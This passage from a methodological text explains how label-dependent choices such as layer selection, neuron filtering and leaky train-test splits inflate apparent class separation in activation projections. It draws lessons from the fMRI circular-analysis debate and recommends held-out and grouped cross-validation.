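A projection can fit noise even when the classes differ. In *Function Preserving Projection for Scalable Exploration of High-Dimensional Data*, Liu, Anirudh and colleagues (2019) fitted an LDA projection to part of a dataset of 801 gene-expression samples from five classes, with 20,531 features per sample. The projection separated the training samples but failed entirely to separate the test samples, and only three of the features contributed to it.

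Their own method looks for a flat projection from which a simple model can predict the labels. When the model was a classifier, the projection separated the test samples too, so the classes do differ. When they instead treated the five labels as five yes-or-no quantities and fitted a regression to each, the training plot again showed five groups, but the test plot did not. The fit was also not clearly better than fits to randomised labels (*p* = 0.17). The same data and labels produced three pictures that looked convincing on the training samples, but only one was reliable. A failed test shows that an axis is wrong, but a different axis may still work.

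Supervised versions of UMAP are harder to assess with the formulas above. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points so that linked ones lie close together. De Bodt and colleagues describe supervised variants of several such methods, which use the classes to alter the distances or links. In the standard UMAP software, supplying class labels cuts the weight of every link between points of different classes, by default to less than 1 per cent of its original value. If the labels are random and there are two equally large classes, about half of all links join different classes. Weakening those links leaves two groups of points that are only very weakly linked to each other, which the algorithm will tend to draw as separate clusters.

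More data probably won't fix this, because supervised UMAP weakens the same share of links regardless of the number of points. A supervised UMAP plot provides very little evidence about the activations unless the researcher fits the projection on some points and then uses it to plot new points without their labels.

Linear projections, by contrast, show little separation by chance when they are fitted to enough data. Liu and colleagues also projected the activations of two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-101, for 1.28 million photographs in five broad categories. Each AlexNet activation has 4,096 numbers, so with this many photographs even LDA would show a chance gap of less than 0.2 standard deviations between two categories of average size. The categories separated better in ResNet-101 than in AlexNet, and the researchers suggest that this may explain ResNet-101's lower error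 rate.

The labels could still have affected the figure through the networks' training. The photographs were the standard training set for such networks, and the five categories are groupings of that set's labels. If both networks had trained on these images, as is usual, their activations already reflected a fit to those labels. A network can separate its training images better than new ones, so comparing what the two had learned would require photographs from outside the training set.

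### Choosing the best layer

Labels can also enter through choices made before the projection, such as the choice of layer. Suppose the labels are random, so no layer has any real signal. A researcher fits an axis at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, scores 100 new sentences (50 per class) along each axis, and reports the layer with the highest AUROC.

At a single layer, the AUROC averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of √((2*n*+1)/(12*n*²)), which is 0.058 for *n* = 50. If the layers' scores were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 0.62. But in a language model each layer adds its output to the activation it receives and passes on the sum, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and similar scores. A crude way to allow for this is to treat the layers as a few blocks, with identical scores inside a block and independent scores between blocks.

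| Independent blocks | Average AUROC of the best layer | Chance that it exceeds 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 29% |
| 32 | 0.62 | 75% |

The sentences were not used to fit the axes, but they were used to choose which axis to report, so the reported score is not a held-out score. The inflation is modest compared with the effect of fitting an axis in-sample, which gives 0.84 with fifty points per class and an effective dimension of 50. It is still large enough to make an absent effect look like a weak finding, and it grows as the test set shrinks. With 20 sentences per class and eight blocks, the best layer would average 0.63. A researcher can avoid the problem by repeating the choice of layer inside each fold of a cross-validation.

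Choosing a layer by its in-sample gap is worse, because the gap expected by chance differs systematically between layers. In the small model Oskin measured, fifty randomly labelled examples per class would give an expected gap of 0.6 standard deviations in the middle layers and 1.7 at the last, so the last layer would be chosen nearly every time. A graph of in-sample separation by layer would rise towards the end of the network, and a reader could easily mistake this for a concept gradually forming.

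*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) selects a layer by the distance between its classes, so its plot needs a check of this kind. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a layer. They study whether one can tell from a language model's activations that its solution to a problem is correct. For each solution, they subtract the activations at the start of the model's written reasoning from those at the end, then average the results separately for 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions. They give a new solution the label of the nearer average, using the mean distance over all layers.

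The test problems were separate from those used to compute the averages, which came from the MATH collection and from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, up to 2023. The method correctly classified 80.9 per cent of the smallest model's solutions on the 2024 AIME and 85.2 per cent on the 2025 AIME. No selection of layers inflated these scores.

Liang and colleagues show PCA plots for a shallow, a middle and the final layer, with points coloured by correctness, and a graph of the distance between the two class averages at every layer, which rises with depth. With 10,000 solutions per class, chance differences are too small to explain much of the rise. If the effective dimension were 100, chance would produce a gap of only 0.14 standard deviations. But the graph shows raw distances, and activations usually grow larger in later layers, which can increase the distance without improving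 the separation. Dividing by the spread within classes would show whether the separation improves. The PCA plots are some evidence that it does, since the classes overlap in shallow layers and form compact clusters in the final ones.

### Choosing positions, components and settings

Choosing the token position has the same effect as choosing the layer, and the numbers of options multiply, so ten positions at 32 layers make 320 candidates. If all the candidates were independent, the best AUROC on fifty random examples per class would average about 0.67.

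After running PCA, a researcher must choose which components to plot. De Bodt and colleagues describe plotting successive pairs as common practice, and the review *Detecting and Quantifying Variability in Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics Datasets* warns that the clusters a reader sees can depend on the pair. Ten components give 45 pairs. With fifty random examples per class, the classes are just under 0.3 standard deviations apart in a typical pair and a little under 0.5 in the best pair. Searching a few components therefore does little harm on its own, because PCA fixes each axis before the labels are used.

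Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP have settings that change the picture, which makes it harder to count how many pictures someone could have chosen from. In their review, De Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several methods and settings, since each brings out different structure. They also cite a user study in which people preferred eye-catching embeddings, and how well the classes separated influenced that preference. Someone who tries ten embeddings and publishes the most attractive one is therefore selecting by label, even if unintentionally. De Bodt and colleagues advise authors to report the range they tried and to put alternative embeddings in a supplement.

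### Choosing neurons and examples

Keeping only the neurons that correlate with the label can distort the figure much more. In the earlier isotropic example, with 4,096 independent coordinates, fifty points per class and random labels, a researcher might keep the 20 coordinates whose class averages differ most and run PCA on those. The averages differ by about 0.6 standard deviations in each of these coordinates. Together, the 20 coordinates give a gap of 2.8 standard deviations along the difference of means, compared with 0.9 for 20 picked at random.

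PCA will then find the gap without using labels, because the distance between the classes has become the largest source of variance. The first principal component should show a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations and an AUROC of about 0.95. The effect would be smaller if the neurons were correlated. A caption that calls the figure a PCA plot would be accurate but misleading unless it also explained how the researcher chose the neurons. Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they select responsive locations.

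Filtering the examples can create separation along any axis. Suppose the scores form a single cloud with random labels A and B, and the researcher discards every A below the median and every B above it as ambiguous or mislabelled. The remaining half of the points separate perfectly, with a gap of 2.6 standard deviations. Few people would filter this bluntly, but removing the examples that a probe misclassifies comes close.

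Other filters change what the figure shows. A researcher who wants a direction for truth might keep only the statements that the model judges correctly, reasoning that the model must know a fact to represent it. Among the remaining statements, the true ones are exactly those that the model calls true. A separation could then reflect either truth or the answer that the model is about to give, and the plot cannot show which.

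### Normalising with the labels in view

Researchers sometimes adjust data to remove a nuisance, such as the difference between two prompt templates, while keeping the difference between classes. They commonly fit a regression with both template and class as predictors, then subtract only the estimated template effect. This works well if both templates contain the same mix of classes. Otherwise, errors in the estimated template effect turn into differences between the classes.

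Suppose 45 of the 50 A's and 5 of the 50 B's use the first template, and the rest use the second. The regression can separate the effect of class from that of template only by relying heavily on the ten exceptions. In each coordinate, the difference between the adjusted class averages that arises by chance has a standard deviation of 0.33σ, compared with 0.2σ without the adjustment. The adjusted plot therefore shows as much false separation as an unadjusted plot with 18 examples per class, although it contains 100 points.

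Subtracting each template's average without using the labels prevents this inflation, but here it would also remove nearly two thirds of any real difference between the classes. Writing equal numbers of A's and B's for each template is better.

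## What did brain imaging learn about using data twice?

Neuroscientists argued publicly about circular analysis in 2009, after two papers showed how common it was in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Researchers usually pick the voxels that respond to the experiment and then analyse those in detail. This can be circular if both steps use the same recordings.

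Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. In 57 of them (42 per cent), at least one analysis of selected data was not independent of the selection. Another 20 gave too little detail to judge. A paper's main claim might rest on other analyses, and the distortion might be small, so the researchers did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. To find out how large the distortion could be, they ran common analyses on data for which they knew the right answer.

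### A clean split that did not help

In the first experiment, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects, reveals the object's category and the task.

1. Using all the scanner runs, keep every voxel that differs between any two conditions at *p* < 0.001.
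2. Set aside the odd runs for training and the even runs for testing.
3. Average the activity pattern for each condition, separately in the two halves.
4. Compare two conditions at a time, and give each test pattern the label of the training pattern that it resembles more.

They then repeated the analysis on random numbers, and repeated both versions with voxels chosen independently of the test runs.

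| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy, voxels chosen on all runs | Accuracy, voxels chosen independently |
|---|---|---|
| Object category, real data | Over 90% | About 75% |
| Task, real data | Over 90% | Chance (50%) |
| Either, random numbers | Similar to the real data | Chance (50%) |

The category result became weaker, and the task result disappeared. The training and test runs were separate throughout, but the first step had favoured voxels whose noise happened to match between the two halves of the data.

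The same thing can happen with a network's neurons. In the earlier example, 100 sentences were labelled at random and each had 4,096 independent coordinates. Suppose a researcher uses all 100 sentences to choose the 20 coordinates whose class averages differ most, then fits a difference of means on half the sentences and classifies the other half. The expected accuracy is about 88 per cent, even though the labels are random.

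Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no neuroscience paper that had trained and tested a classifier on exactly the same data. Researchers recognised that error, but often missed it when they used the test data to choose which voxels to analyse.

### A real region with a false difference

The second experiment was a simulation in which the selected region really was active. In a volume of 18,000 voxels, a block of 100 responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The researchers searched the volume for voxels that responded more to A than to D, corrected for the number of voxels tested, and found the block. They then averaged those voxels and tested whether the response was stronger to A than to B.

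The true difference was zero, so a test at the 0.05 level should have come out significant in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it did in 20. At the 0.01 level, it did in 9 instead of 1. The extra false positives came from the edge of the block, where noise brought some borderline voxels into the selection by raising their response to A and kept others out by lowering it. Correcting for multiple tests limits how often a search finds a region where there is none, so it did not prevent these errors at the edge of a real region.

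A comparable mistake with activations would be to select neurons that respond more to true statements about cities than to false statements about animals, and then report that they respond more to true statements about cities than to true statements about animals.

### From selecting to weighting

These experiments are relevant to projections because selecting voxels means giving each one a weight of one or zero. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe a simple classifier that instead weights each voxel by its *t* value, which is the difference between its responses to A and B divided by the standard error. If all voxels are equally noisy, these weights give the difference-of-means direction.

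For the 100 random sentences, the difference-of-means direction gives a gap of 12.8 standard deviations. Replacing its finer weights with an equally weighted sum of the coordinates in which the A's have the higher average still gives a gap of 7.2.

Brain imaging has some protection against overfitting that neural network studies lack. A region of interest is usually a connected blob of voxels, and researchers often smooth their images, so the selection cannot fit the noise in each voxel separately. The coordinates of an activation have no such spatial arrangement, so choosing neurons from anywhere in a layer is more like choosing scattered voxels, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider far more prone to overfitting.

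Sorting has a similar effect. Another simulation gave 500 channels random responses to four conditions, grouped the channels by the condition with the highest response, and plotted each group's average. Every group appeared strongly tuned to its own condition. On average, noise alone gives a response of 1.03 standard deviations to the preferred condition and −0.34 to each of the others. Grouping a network's neurons by their preferred concept, then plotting each group's average response to the inputs used for grouping, would produce the same kind of figure.

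### Correlations that were too high

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, began with published correlations that seemed too high. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) had reported a correlation of 0.88, in 13 people, between activity in one brain region during social rejection and the distress they felt. Sander and colleagues (2005) had reported 0.96 between activity in another region and proneness to anxiety.

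Measurement error should make such values very rare. The reliability of a measure is, roughly, its correlation with a repeat of itself, and it limits the correlation that anyone can expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality questionnaires seldom have a reliability above 0.8, and fMRI measures seldom above 0.7. At those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between a personality trait and brain activity would give an expected correlation of about 0.74.

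"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" covered 55 papers with 274 significant correlations. Researchers from 53 of the papers answered questions about how they had computed the correlations. In 28 of those papers, they had correlated every voxel with the behavioural score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

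To show the effect of this procedure, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people, 10,000 voxels of noise and a random behavioural score. They kept the voxels whose correlation with the score was positive and significant at the 0.01 level. With only 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above about 0.7 to pass this test. Averaging the selected voxels raises the correlation further, because they share the noise that matches the score, while the rest mostly cancels out. The average of 100 such voxels would correlate with the score at more than 0.99. A wide gap between classes of randomly labelled activations arises in the same way.

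Many of the surveyed papers included a scatterplot of the selected voxels, presumably to show that the correlation did not depend on one or two outliers. The simulation produced an equally convincing scatterplot from noise, so the plots did not establish this.

Circular selection can also make an effect look specific. Takahashi and colleagues (2006) found a region whose activity correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and another with 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. But they had selected each region for its correlation in one sex, so only the high values were circular. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could give the same pattern. A researcher could easily make the same mistake by showing that a concept direction separates the examples used to fit it but not examples of another concept. This compares an in-sample gap with a held-out one, so it does not show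 that the direction is specific to the first concept.

### What the criticised researchers conceded

The critique had circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, made three main objections. First, the papers had tested for correlations across the whole brain in a single step, and the published values merely described the results of that test. Second, noise alone would rarely produce a large correlation with typical numbers of participants. Third, the critics' own data suggested a bias of only about 0.12. They accepted that the published correlations were biased, and called this a well-known consequence of running many tests.

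In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search of the whole brain is a valid test. But they disputed the claim that researchers had used the correlations only as description. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute (2005), for example, had claimed that brain activity explained 74 per cent of the variance in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, compared with 16 per cent for a questionnaire, even though only the brain figure came from selected voxels.

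On the second objection, they conceded that noise would seldom produce a correlation of 0.8 in a study with 18 people, the average in the survey. But the studies that reported correlations that high averaged 12 people.

The estimate of 0.12 is weak evidence because it compares different studies. It is the average circular correlation minus the average non-circular one, which may also be too high because journals prefer significant results. Reanalysing the same data is a better way to measure the bias, but Vul and colleagues knew of only one case where this had been done. Poldrack and Mumford (2008) had found that a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when they kept selection and measurement separate, which reduced the share of variance explained from 66 to 31 per cent.

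Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses. Another commentator, Yarkoni, pointed out that small samples mattered too, since large correlations tended to come from small studies whether or not the analysis was circular. The chance gap in a projection also tends to be larger when the sample is small.

Other commentators thought the critique was exaggerated or unoriginal. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, said that it came down to points the field already knew, such as the need to correct for multiple tests. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the problem a form of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. But knowing about a correction does not ensure that people apply it properly. Vul and colleagues found papers that treated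 clusters of ten voxels as almost certainly real, although noise would produce such a cluster in nearly every analysis. (Omitting the correction altogether is how another group came to find "activity" in a dead salmon, the experiment to which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* owes its title.)

Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, explain how both sides could be partly right. A valid test can show that a correlation is not zero even when the reported size of the correlation is far too large. Likewise, a researcher might use a sound test to establish that two classes of activations differ, and still publish a plot of a projection fitted to the labels in which a true gap of 2 standard deviations looks like 13.

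The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman also doubted that the null hypothesis of zero correlation was very interesting, because with enough people almost every voxel would show some difference. They proposed estimating all the correlations in one model, which pulls each estimate towards the overall average and pulls the noisiest furthest. Subtracting the gap expected by chance from the observed gap serves a similar purpose more crudely.

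### The policy for avoiding circularity

Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results" and worry that this gives authors and journals an incentive to tolerate it. They recommend three steps.

1. Avoid selecting if possible. Analyse every voxel and correct for the number of tests. The equivalent for a network would be to report the held-out separation at every layer rather than only at the best one.
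2. If selection is necessary, show that the result would be statistically independent of the selection if there were no effect. In that case, use all the data for both.
3. Otherwise, split the data and use one part to select and the other to measure. With cross-validation, repeat the selection in every fold.

If none of these is feasible, they suggest simulating the effect of the selection, though they knew of no example of this in 2009. As a last resort, they suggest publishing the biased result with a visible mark.

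The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher selects neurons that respond strongly to the two classes on average, then compares the classes. The selection uses the sum A + B, and the comparison uses the difference A − B. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so it seems that the selection cannot favour either class.

But the two estimates have to be uncorrelated, and orthogonal weights do not ensure that. With *n*_A and *n*_B independent measurements, each with variance σ², the covariance between the estimated sum and the estimated difference is

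σ² × (1/*n*_A − 1/*n*_B),

which is zero only if the classes are equally large. With 150 A's and 50 B's, the correlation between the two estimates is −0.5. The average of the B's is noisier, so a neuron with a high sum often owes it to a chance excess in B. If the neurons do not really differ, and the researcher keeps the 1 per cent with the highest sums, the response to B will exceed the response to A by about 1.3 standard errors in a typical selected neuron.

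Equal class sizes are not enough if one class varies more than the other, because the more variable class still has a noisier average. In fMRI, noise that carries over from one moment to the next can also create a correlation. Selecting neurons with a test that detects differences in either direction does not solve the problem. The selected neurons will tend to have large positive or negative differences, so ordinary tests on them will come out significant too often.

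### How far did practice change?

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2008 survey, so we can't easily say how much less common circular analysis has become. A decade later, Makin and Orban de Xivry still listed it among ten mistakes that keep appearing in journals. Their list comes from a journal club and their experience as reviewers and editors, so it does not measure how often the mistake occurs.

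Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in about a decade made a different error, which was to test a new idea against a null hypothesis that left out relevant known facts, so that the idea passed almost automatically. Rubinov calls this circular analysis of knowledge, as opposed to noise. Fresh data will not expose this error, since swear words, for example, could separate toxic comments from harmless ones in every new sample.

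Some papers do follow the advice of 2009. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* (2024) explored half of its data, publicly recorded its hypotheses, and tested them on the other half. A link between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex did not hold up in the second half. *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits across regions, networks, signatures* (2025) measured its effect size in a hold-out sample. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* (2020) reported correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 between activity in chosen regions and scores on questionnaires and tests, far below the correlations that puzzled Vul and colleagues. Three papers are too few to show what most researchers do.

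Hanson (2022) complains in *The Failure of Blobology* that double dipping is only a new name for testing on the training set, which statisticians already knew to avoid. That is largely true, but most of the neuroscientists who used all their data to choose voxels also knew the rule. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake if they report a probe's accuracy on held-out data but then plot the points used to fit it.

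### Where the analogy with networks fails

The math of selection is the same for voxels and activations, but the randomness has a different source. A scanner gives two different readings when a person sees the same picture twice, whereas a network that processes the same sentence twice produces the same activations, apart from possible rounding differences.

A fitted axis can overfit even without measurement noise. The class averages are exact for the plotted sentences, but the axis can pick up chance differences between the two classes in topic, length and wording. New sentences will differ from the plotted ones in these respects. The σ in the formulas for the chance gap therefore stands for the spread among inputs, not measurement error.

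This affects how to split the data. Vul and colleagues recommended selecting voxels on some scanner runs and measuring the correlation on other runs from the same people. In their reply, they acknowledged that their simulations had included only measurement error, and that they might need to split the data by person instead. Splitting by runs is useless for a network because running the same sentence again gives the same result. Running 100 sentences ten times yields 1,000 points, but with random labels and an effective dimension of 50, the expected gap is still 1.4 standard deviations. With 1,000 different sentences, it would be 0.45.

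Vul and colleagues were suspicious of correlations higher than measurement error should allow, but networks also lack that limit. A perfect separation between two classes can be real, so a very high AUROC is not by itself a sign of a mistake.

New data are much easier to get for a language model than for a brain imaging study. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allowed biased figures partly because a proper analysis might require further experiments, and scanning more people is slow and expensive. A researcher can often run another thousand sentences through a language model in minutes. The main exceptions are inputs that are rare or need expert labels, such as competition problems or real attacks on a model.

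Repeating a study still takes a lot of computation if the claim is about networks in general. Testing a direction on new sentences shows only whether it works for one trained network. To find out whether similar networks also develop it, researchers have to train several from different random starting weights, much as they have to scan more than one person to support a claim about human brains.

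## What does held-out data settle, and how must the split be made?

Held-out data can show whether new points of the same kind would separate along a fitted axis. The procedure takes five steps.

1. Divide the inputs into a fitting part and a test part.
2. Use only the fitting part for every choice that depends on the labels, including the layer, the token position, the neurons, the examples to discard and the axis itself.
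3. Freeze those choices, along with any averages or scale factors that prepare the activations.
4. Project the test part onto the frozen axis.
5. Draw only the test points, or give them a different symbol from the fitting points, and compute the gap from the test points alone.

Maindonald and Burden (2005), in *Selection bias in plots of microarray or other data*, show how much holding data out can change a figure. They had measurements of 4,190 genes in 24 leukaemia samples from four groups. They picked the nine genes that best separated the groups, fitted an LDA projection and plotted the same samples. The groups separated, and the fitted rule classified 96 per cent of the samples correctly. The same procedure also produced separate groups from a table of random numbers of the same size. When they plotted each sample on axes fitted without it, the random groups merged completely, and the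 real ones showed very little separation.

A researcher who compares several layers needs to split the data into three parts, one to fit an axis at each layer, one to choose the layer, and one to measure the result. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), which probes whether language models match names written in different scripts, uses 361 names for fitting, 120 for choosing, and 120 for the final test. In one comparison, the best layer had an accuracy of 0.867 on the names used to choose it and 0.838 on the final test names. Choosing the best-scoring layer tends to cause a small drop like this, but with so few names the drop could also be due to chance.

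### How large is the held-out gap?

The isotropic example shows what a test plot should look like when the concept is really there. Let δ be the true difference between the class means, in within-class standard deviations, and let each class have *n* fitting points in *d* dimensions.

1. The fitted direction is *w* = δ + ε, where ε is the chance difference between the two samples and is nearly at right angles to δ. As before, the two add as squares, so the length of *w* is about √(‖δ‖² + 2*d*/*n*).
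2. New points share the true difference but not the chance one. Their class averages therefore differ along *w* by δ · *w*/‖*w*‖, and δ · *w* is about ‖δ‖².
3. The scatter within each class is one standard deviation in every direction, so no further correction is necessary:

held-out gap ≈ ‖δ‖² / √(‖δ‖² + 2*d*/*n*).

The next table applies this to a true difference of 2 standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions.

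| Fitting points per class | Gap, fitted points | Gap, new points | AUROC, fitted points | AUROC, new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.0 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| No limit (the true axis) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The measured difference is always larger than the true one on the points used for fitting and smaller on new points. With 50 fitting points per class, the fitted direction is mostly noise, so it captures only a small part of a real difference.

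A weak held-out result is therefore poor evidence that the classes do not differ. With 50 test points per class, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.2, so an expected gap of 0.31 will fail an ordinary significance test about two times in three. The researcher might conclude that the network does not represent the concept, even though the class means are 2 standard deviations apart. The researcher could measure the gap more precisely with more test points, but improving the axis would require more fitting points or fewer dimensions.

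Liu and colleagues expect a real pattern to look much the same in the training and test plots. That is a good criterion when data are plentiful. But in the first row of the table, the two plots look nothing alike even though the concept is real, so a mismatch shows only that the fitted axis is unreliable.

For isotropic data, the product of the two gaps is ‖δ‖², so its square root gives the true difference, here √(13.0 × 0.31) ≈ 2. This estimate is rough because there are so few test points. It would be 1.2 if the held-out gap were one standard error lower, and 2.6 if it were one standard error higher.

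The gap between fitted and new points is smaller for real activations because their effective dimension *D* is lower than *d*. If the concept lies along a direction with about as much variance as the chance difference, *D* replaces *d* in the formula. With *D* = 50 and 50 fitting points per class, a true difference of 2 would appear as 2.4 in the fitted points and 1.6 in new ones. A concept along a direction of unusually high variance is harder to detect.

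### Cross-validation

Splitting a small data set leaves less data for both fitting and testing. If the researcher has only 50 sentences per class and fits on half of them, the expected held-out gap in the isotropic example falls to 0.22, with only 25 test sentences per class to measure it. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into ten parts, fits on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing once. Each fit uses 45 sentences per class, which gives an expected gap of 0.29, and all 100 sentences are used for testing.

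As in brain imaging, the researcher must repeat every label-dependent choice in each fold. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured how skipping this step changes the estimated error. One of their data sets had 2,000 genes from 62 colon samples, 40 of them tumours. They picked genes one at a time for a two-class LDA rule, keeping whichever gave the lowest cross-validated error. With three genes, that error was 6.5 per cent. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, it was about 15 per cent. For a set of leukaemia samples, repeating the selection raised the error from zero to about 5 per cent.

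They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times and used a support vector machine with its own method of selecting genes. When they selected genes before cross-validating, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10 per cent with only eight. When they repeated the selection in each fold, the error was 40 to 45 per cent. This is about what one would expect from meaningless labels, since a classifier that guesses at random in the proportions 40 to 22 is wrong 46 per cent of the time.

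Ambroise and McLachlan warn that repeating the selection in each cross-validation fold will usually yield different genes, with at most a few in common with the original selection. The same is likely for neurons, so a good cross-validated score supports the selection procedure, not the particular list of neurons it returned on the full data.

### Plotting cross-validated points

The axes also differ between folds. In five-fold cross-validation, any two folds share three quarters of their fitting points. With random labels in the isotropic example, their difference-of-means directions are about 41 degrees apart, or about 27 degrees with ten folds. When LDA returns several axes, they can also swap places or change sign from one fold to the next. A plot that pools the scores without aligning the axes therefore mixes points from several coordinate systems.

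Maindonald and Burden's solution starts by computing scores for all samples in one common set of axes. For each fold, they then find the linear transformation that gives the best least-squares match between the scores of that fold's training samples and the common scores. They apply this transformation to the fold's test samples and plot the test samples from all folds together. The transformation for a flat plot has very few parameters, so it can bring little information about the labels back into the figure. They acknowledge that it adds some noise to the positions. Maindonald's *Package 'hddplot'* provides software for the method.

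A single difference-of-means axis needs less work. The researcher can subtract the midpoint of the two training averages from each test score and divide by the training spread, so that zero marks the midpoint in every fold. Pooling predicted classes instead of scores also avoids the problem, because each fold has its own threshold. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) pools predictions for its combined plots and averages accuracy over folds for single runs.

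### Scores below chance

Held-out scores from small samples vary widely. With random labels and ten test points per class, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.13, so values from about 0.25 to 0.75 are unremarkable. A score of 0.35 in one fold is usually due to noise from the small sample.

Cross-validation can also push scores systematically below chance. Suppose there are 50 A's and 50 B's, and a useless classifier always predicts the more common class in its training data. Leaving out one A for testing leaves 49 A's and 50 B's, so the classifier wrongly predicts B. The same happens in reverse for each B, so the accuracy is zero. Keeping the class proportions the same in every fold prevents this. Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten folds over leaving out one sample at a time because the leave-one-out estimate, though nearly unbiased, can vary a great deal from one data set to another.

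### Which sentences are independent?

Everything so far assumes that test points are independent of the fitting points. Test sentences often are not independent, because researchers build data sets from templates, write several questions about the same person, or alter one sentence to make its opposite. Even a random 70/30 split of single words can put "cat" on one side and "cats" on the other.

Suppose the labels are random, but each test sentence has one close relative with the same label in the fitting part, and relatives' activations have correlation *r*. The gap on the test points will then be about *r* times the in-sample gap. With *r* = 0.2, the test gap is 2.6 standard deviations in the isotropic example and about 0.3 if the effective dimension is 50. If the relatives have opposite labels, the gap is the same size with the opposite sign. A random 80/20 split puts a test sentence's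 relative in the fitting part about 80 per cent of the time.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) describes a probe whose data came in pairs with opposite labels. In one version of each example, a passage agreed with a known answer, and in the other it conflicted. A random split of the individual rows often separated the two versions, so the probe had been trained on a near-copy of the test item with the opposite label. At one layer, its held-out accuracy was 0.244. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56.

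More often, leakage inflates the score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests detectors of hallucination (false answers that a model states as fact) on questions about scientists, with several questions per person. A detector based on a small neural network did much better with a random split, where questions about the same person could fall on both sides, than with a split grouped by person. The score of a detector based on perturbations changed little. Part of the difference between the splits may have another cause, since the random split used a single test set and the grouped split used cross-validation.

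Positions in the same sequence can also leak information between the training and test sets. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) feeds models long sequences from random processes with hidden states, then fits a probe to recover from the activations what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state at each position. These beliefs change slowly, so a random split puts test positions between very similar training positions. Over 240 combinations of model and process, the median share of variance recovered fell only from 0.986 with a random split to 0.976 with whole sequences held out. For one slow-changing process, though, it fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

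In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of image models to predict attributes of 1,854 objects, such as having four legs. A probe that has learned to recognise mammals will do well on this attribute if the test set contains other mammals. They compared random splits with splits that held out whole clusters of similar objects or whole categories, such as containers. They also asked ChatGPT to identify similar objects and kept those together in the split, but this hardly changed the score because ChatGPT grouped only 12 per cent of the objects.

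In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), by contrast, grouping all variants of a problem into one fold made almost no difference. The paper's probes detect corrupted reasoning in worked problems.

| Study and model | Kept on one side of the split | Measure | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, small network, Llama | Questions about one person | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.765 |
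| Same, Mistral | Questions about one person | AUROC | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| Same, perturbation method, Llama | Questions about one person | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Yen, Qwen2.5-7B, one layer | Two versions of one example | Accuracy | 0.244 | 0.56 |
| *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Qwen3.5-9B, slow process | Whole sequence | Variance recovered | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Fircă and colleagues, SigLIP | Cluster of objects | F1 above random baseline | 45 | 39.9 |
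| Same | Whole category | F1 above random baseline | 45 | 32.1 |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, five models | Variants of one problem | AUROC | Within 0.003 of grouped | Near-perfect |

These results do not support subtracting a standard amount from accuracy to correct for leakage. The effect depends on how similar the related items are, how flexible the probe is and how strong the real signal is, so a researcher has to run the grouped split to measure it. Some overlap can be harmless. *Same Entity, Different Script* reports that many of its test items used a wrong candidate name that also appeared in the training set. Accuracy was 99.1 per cent on these items and 100 per cent on the others with prompts in Marathi, and 100 per cent on both with prompts in English.

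### New in what respect?

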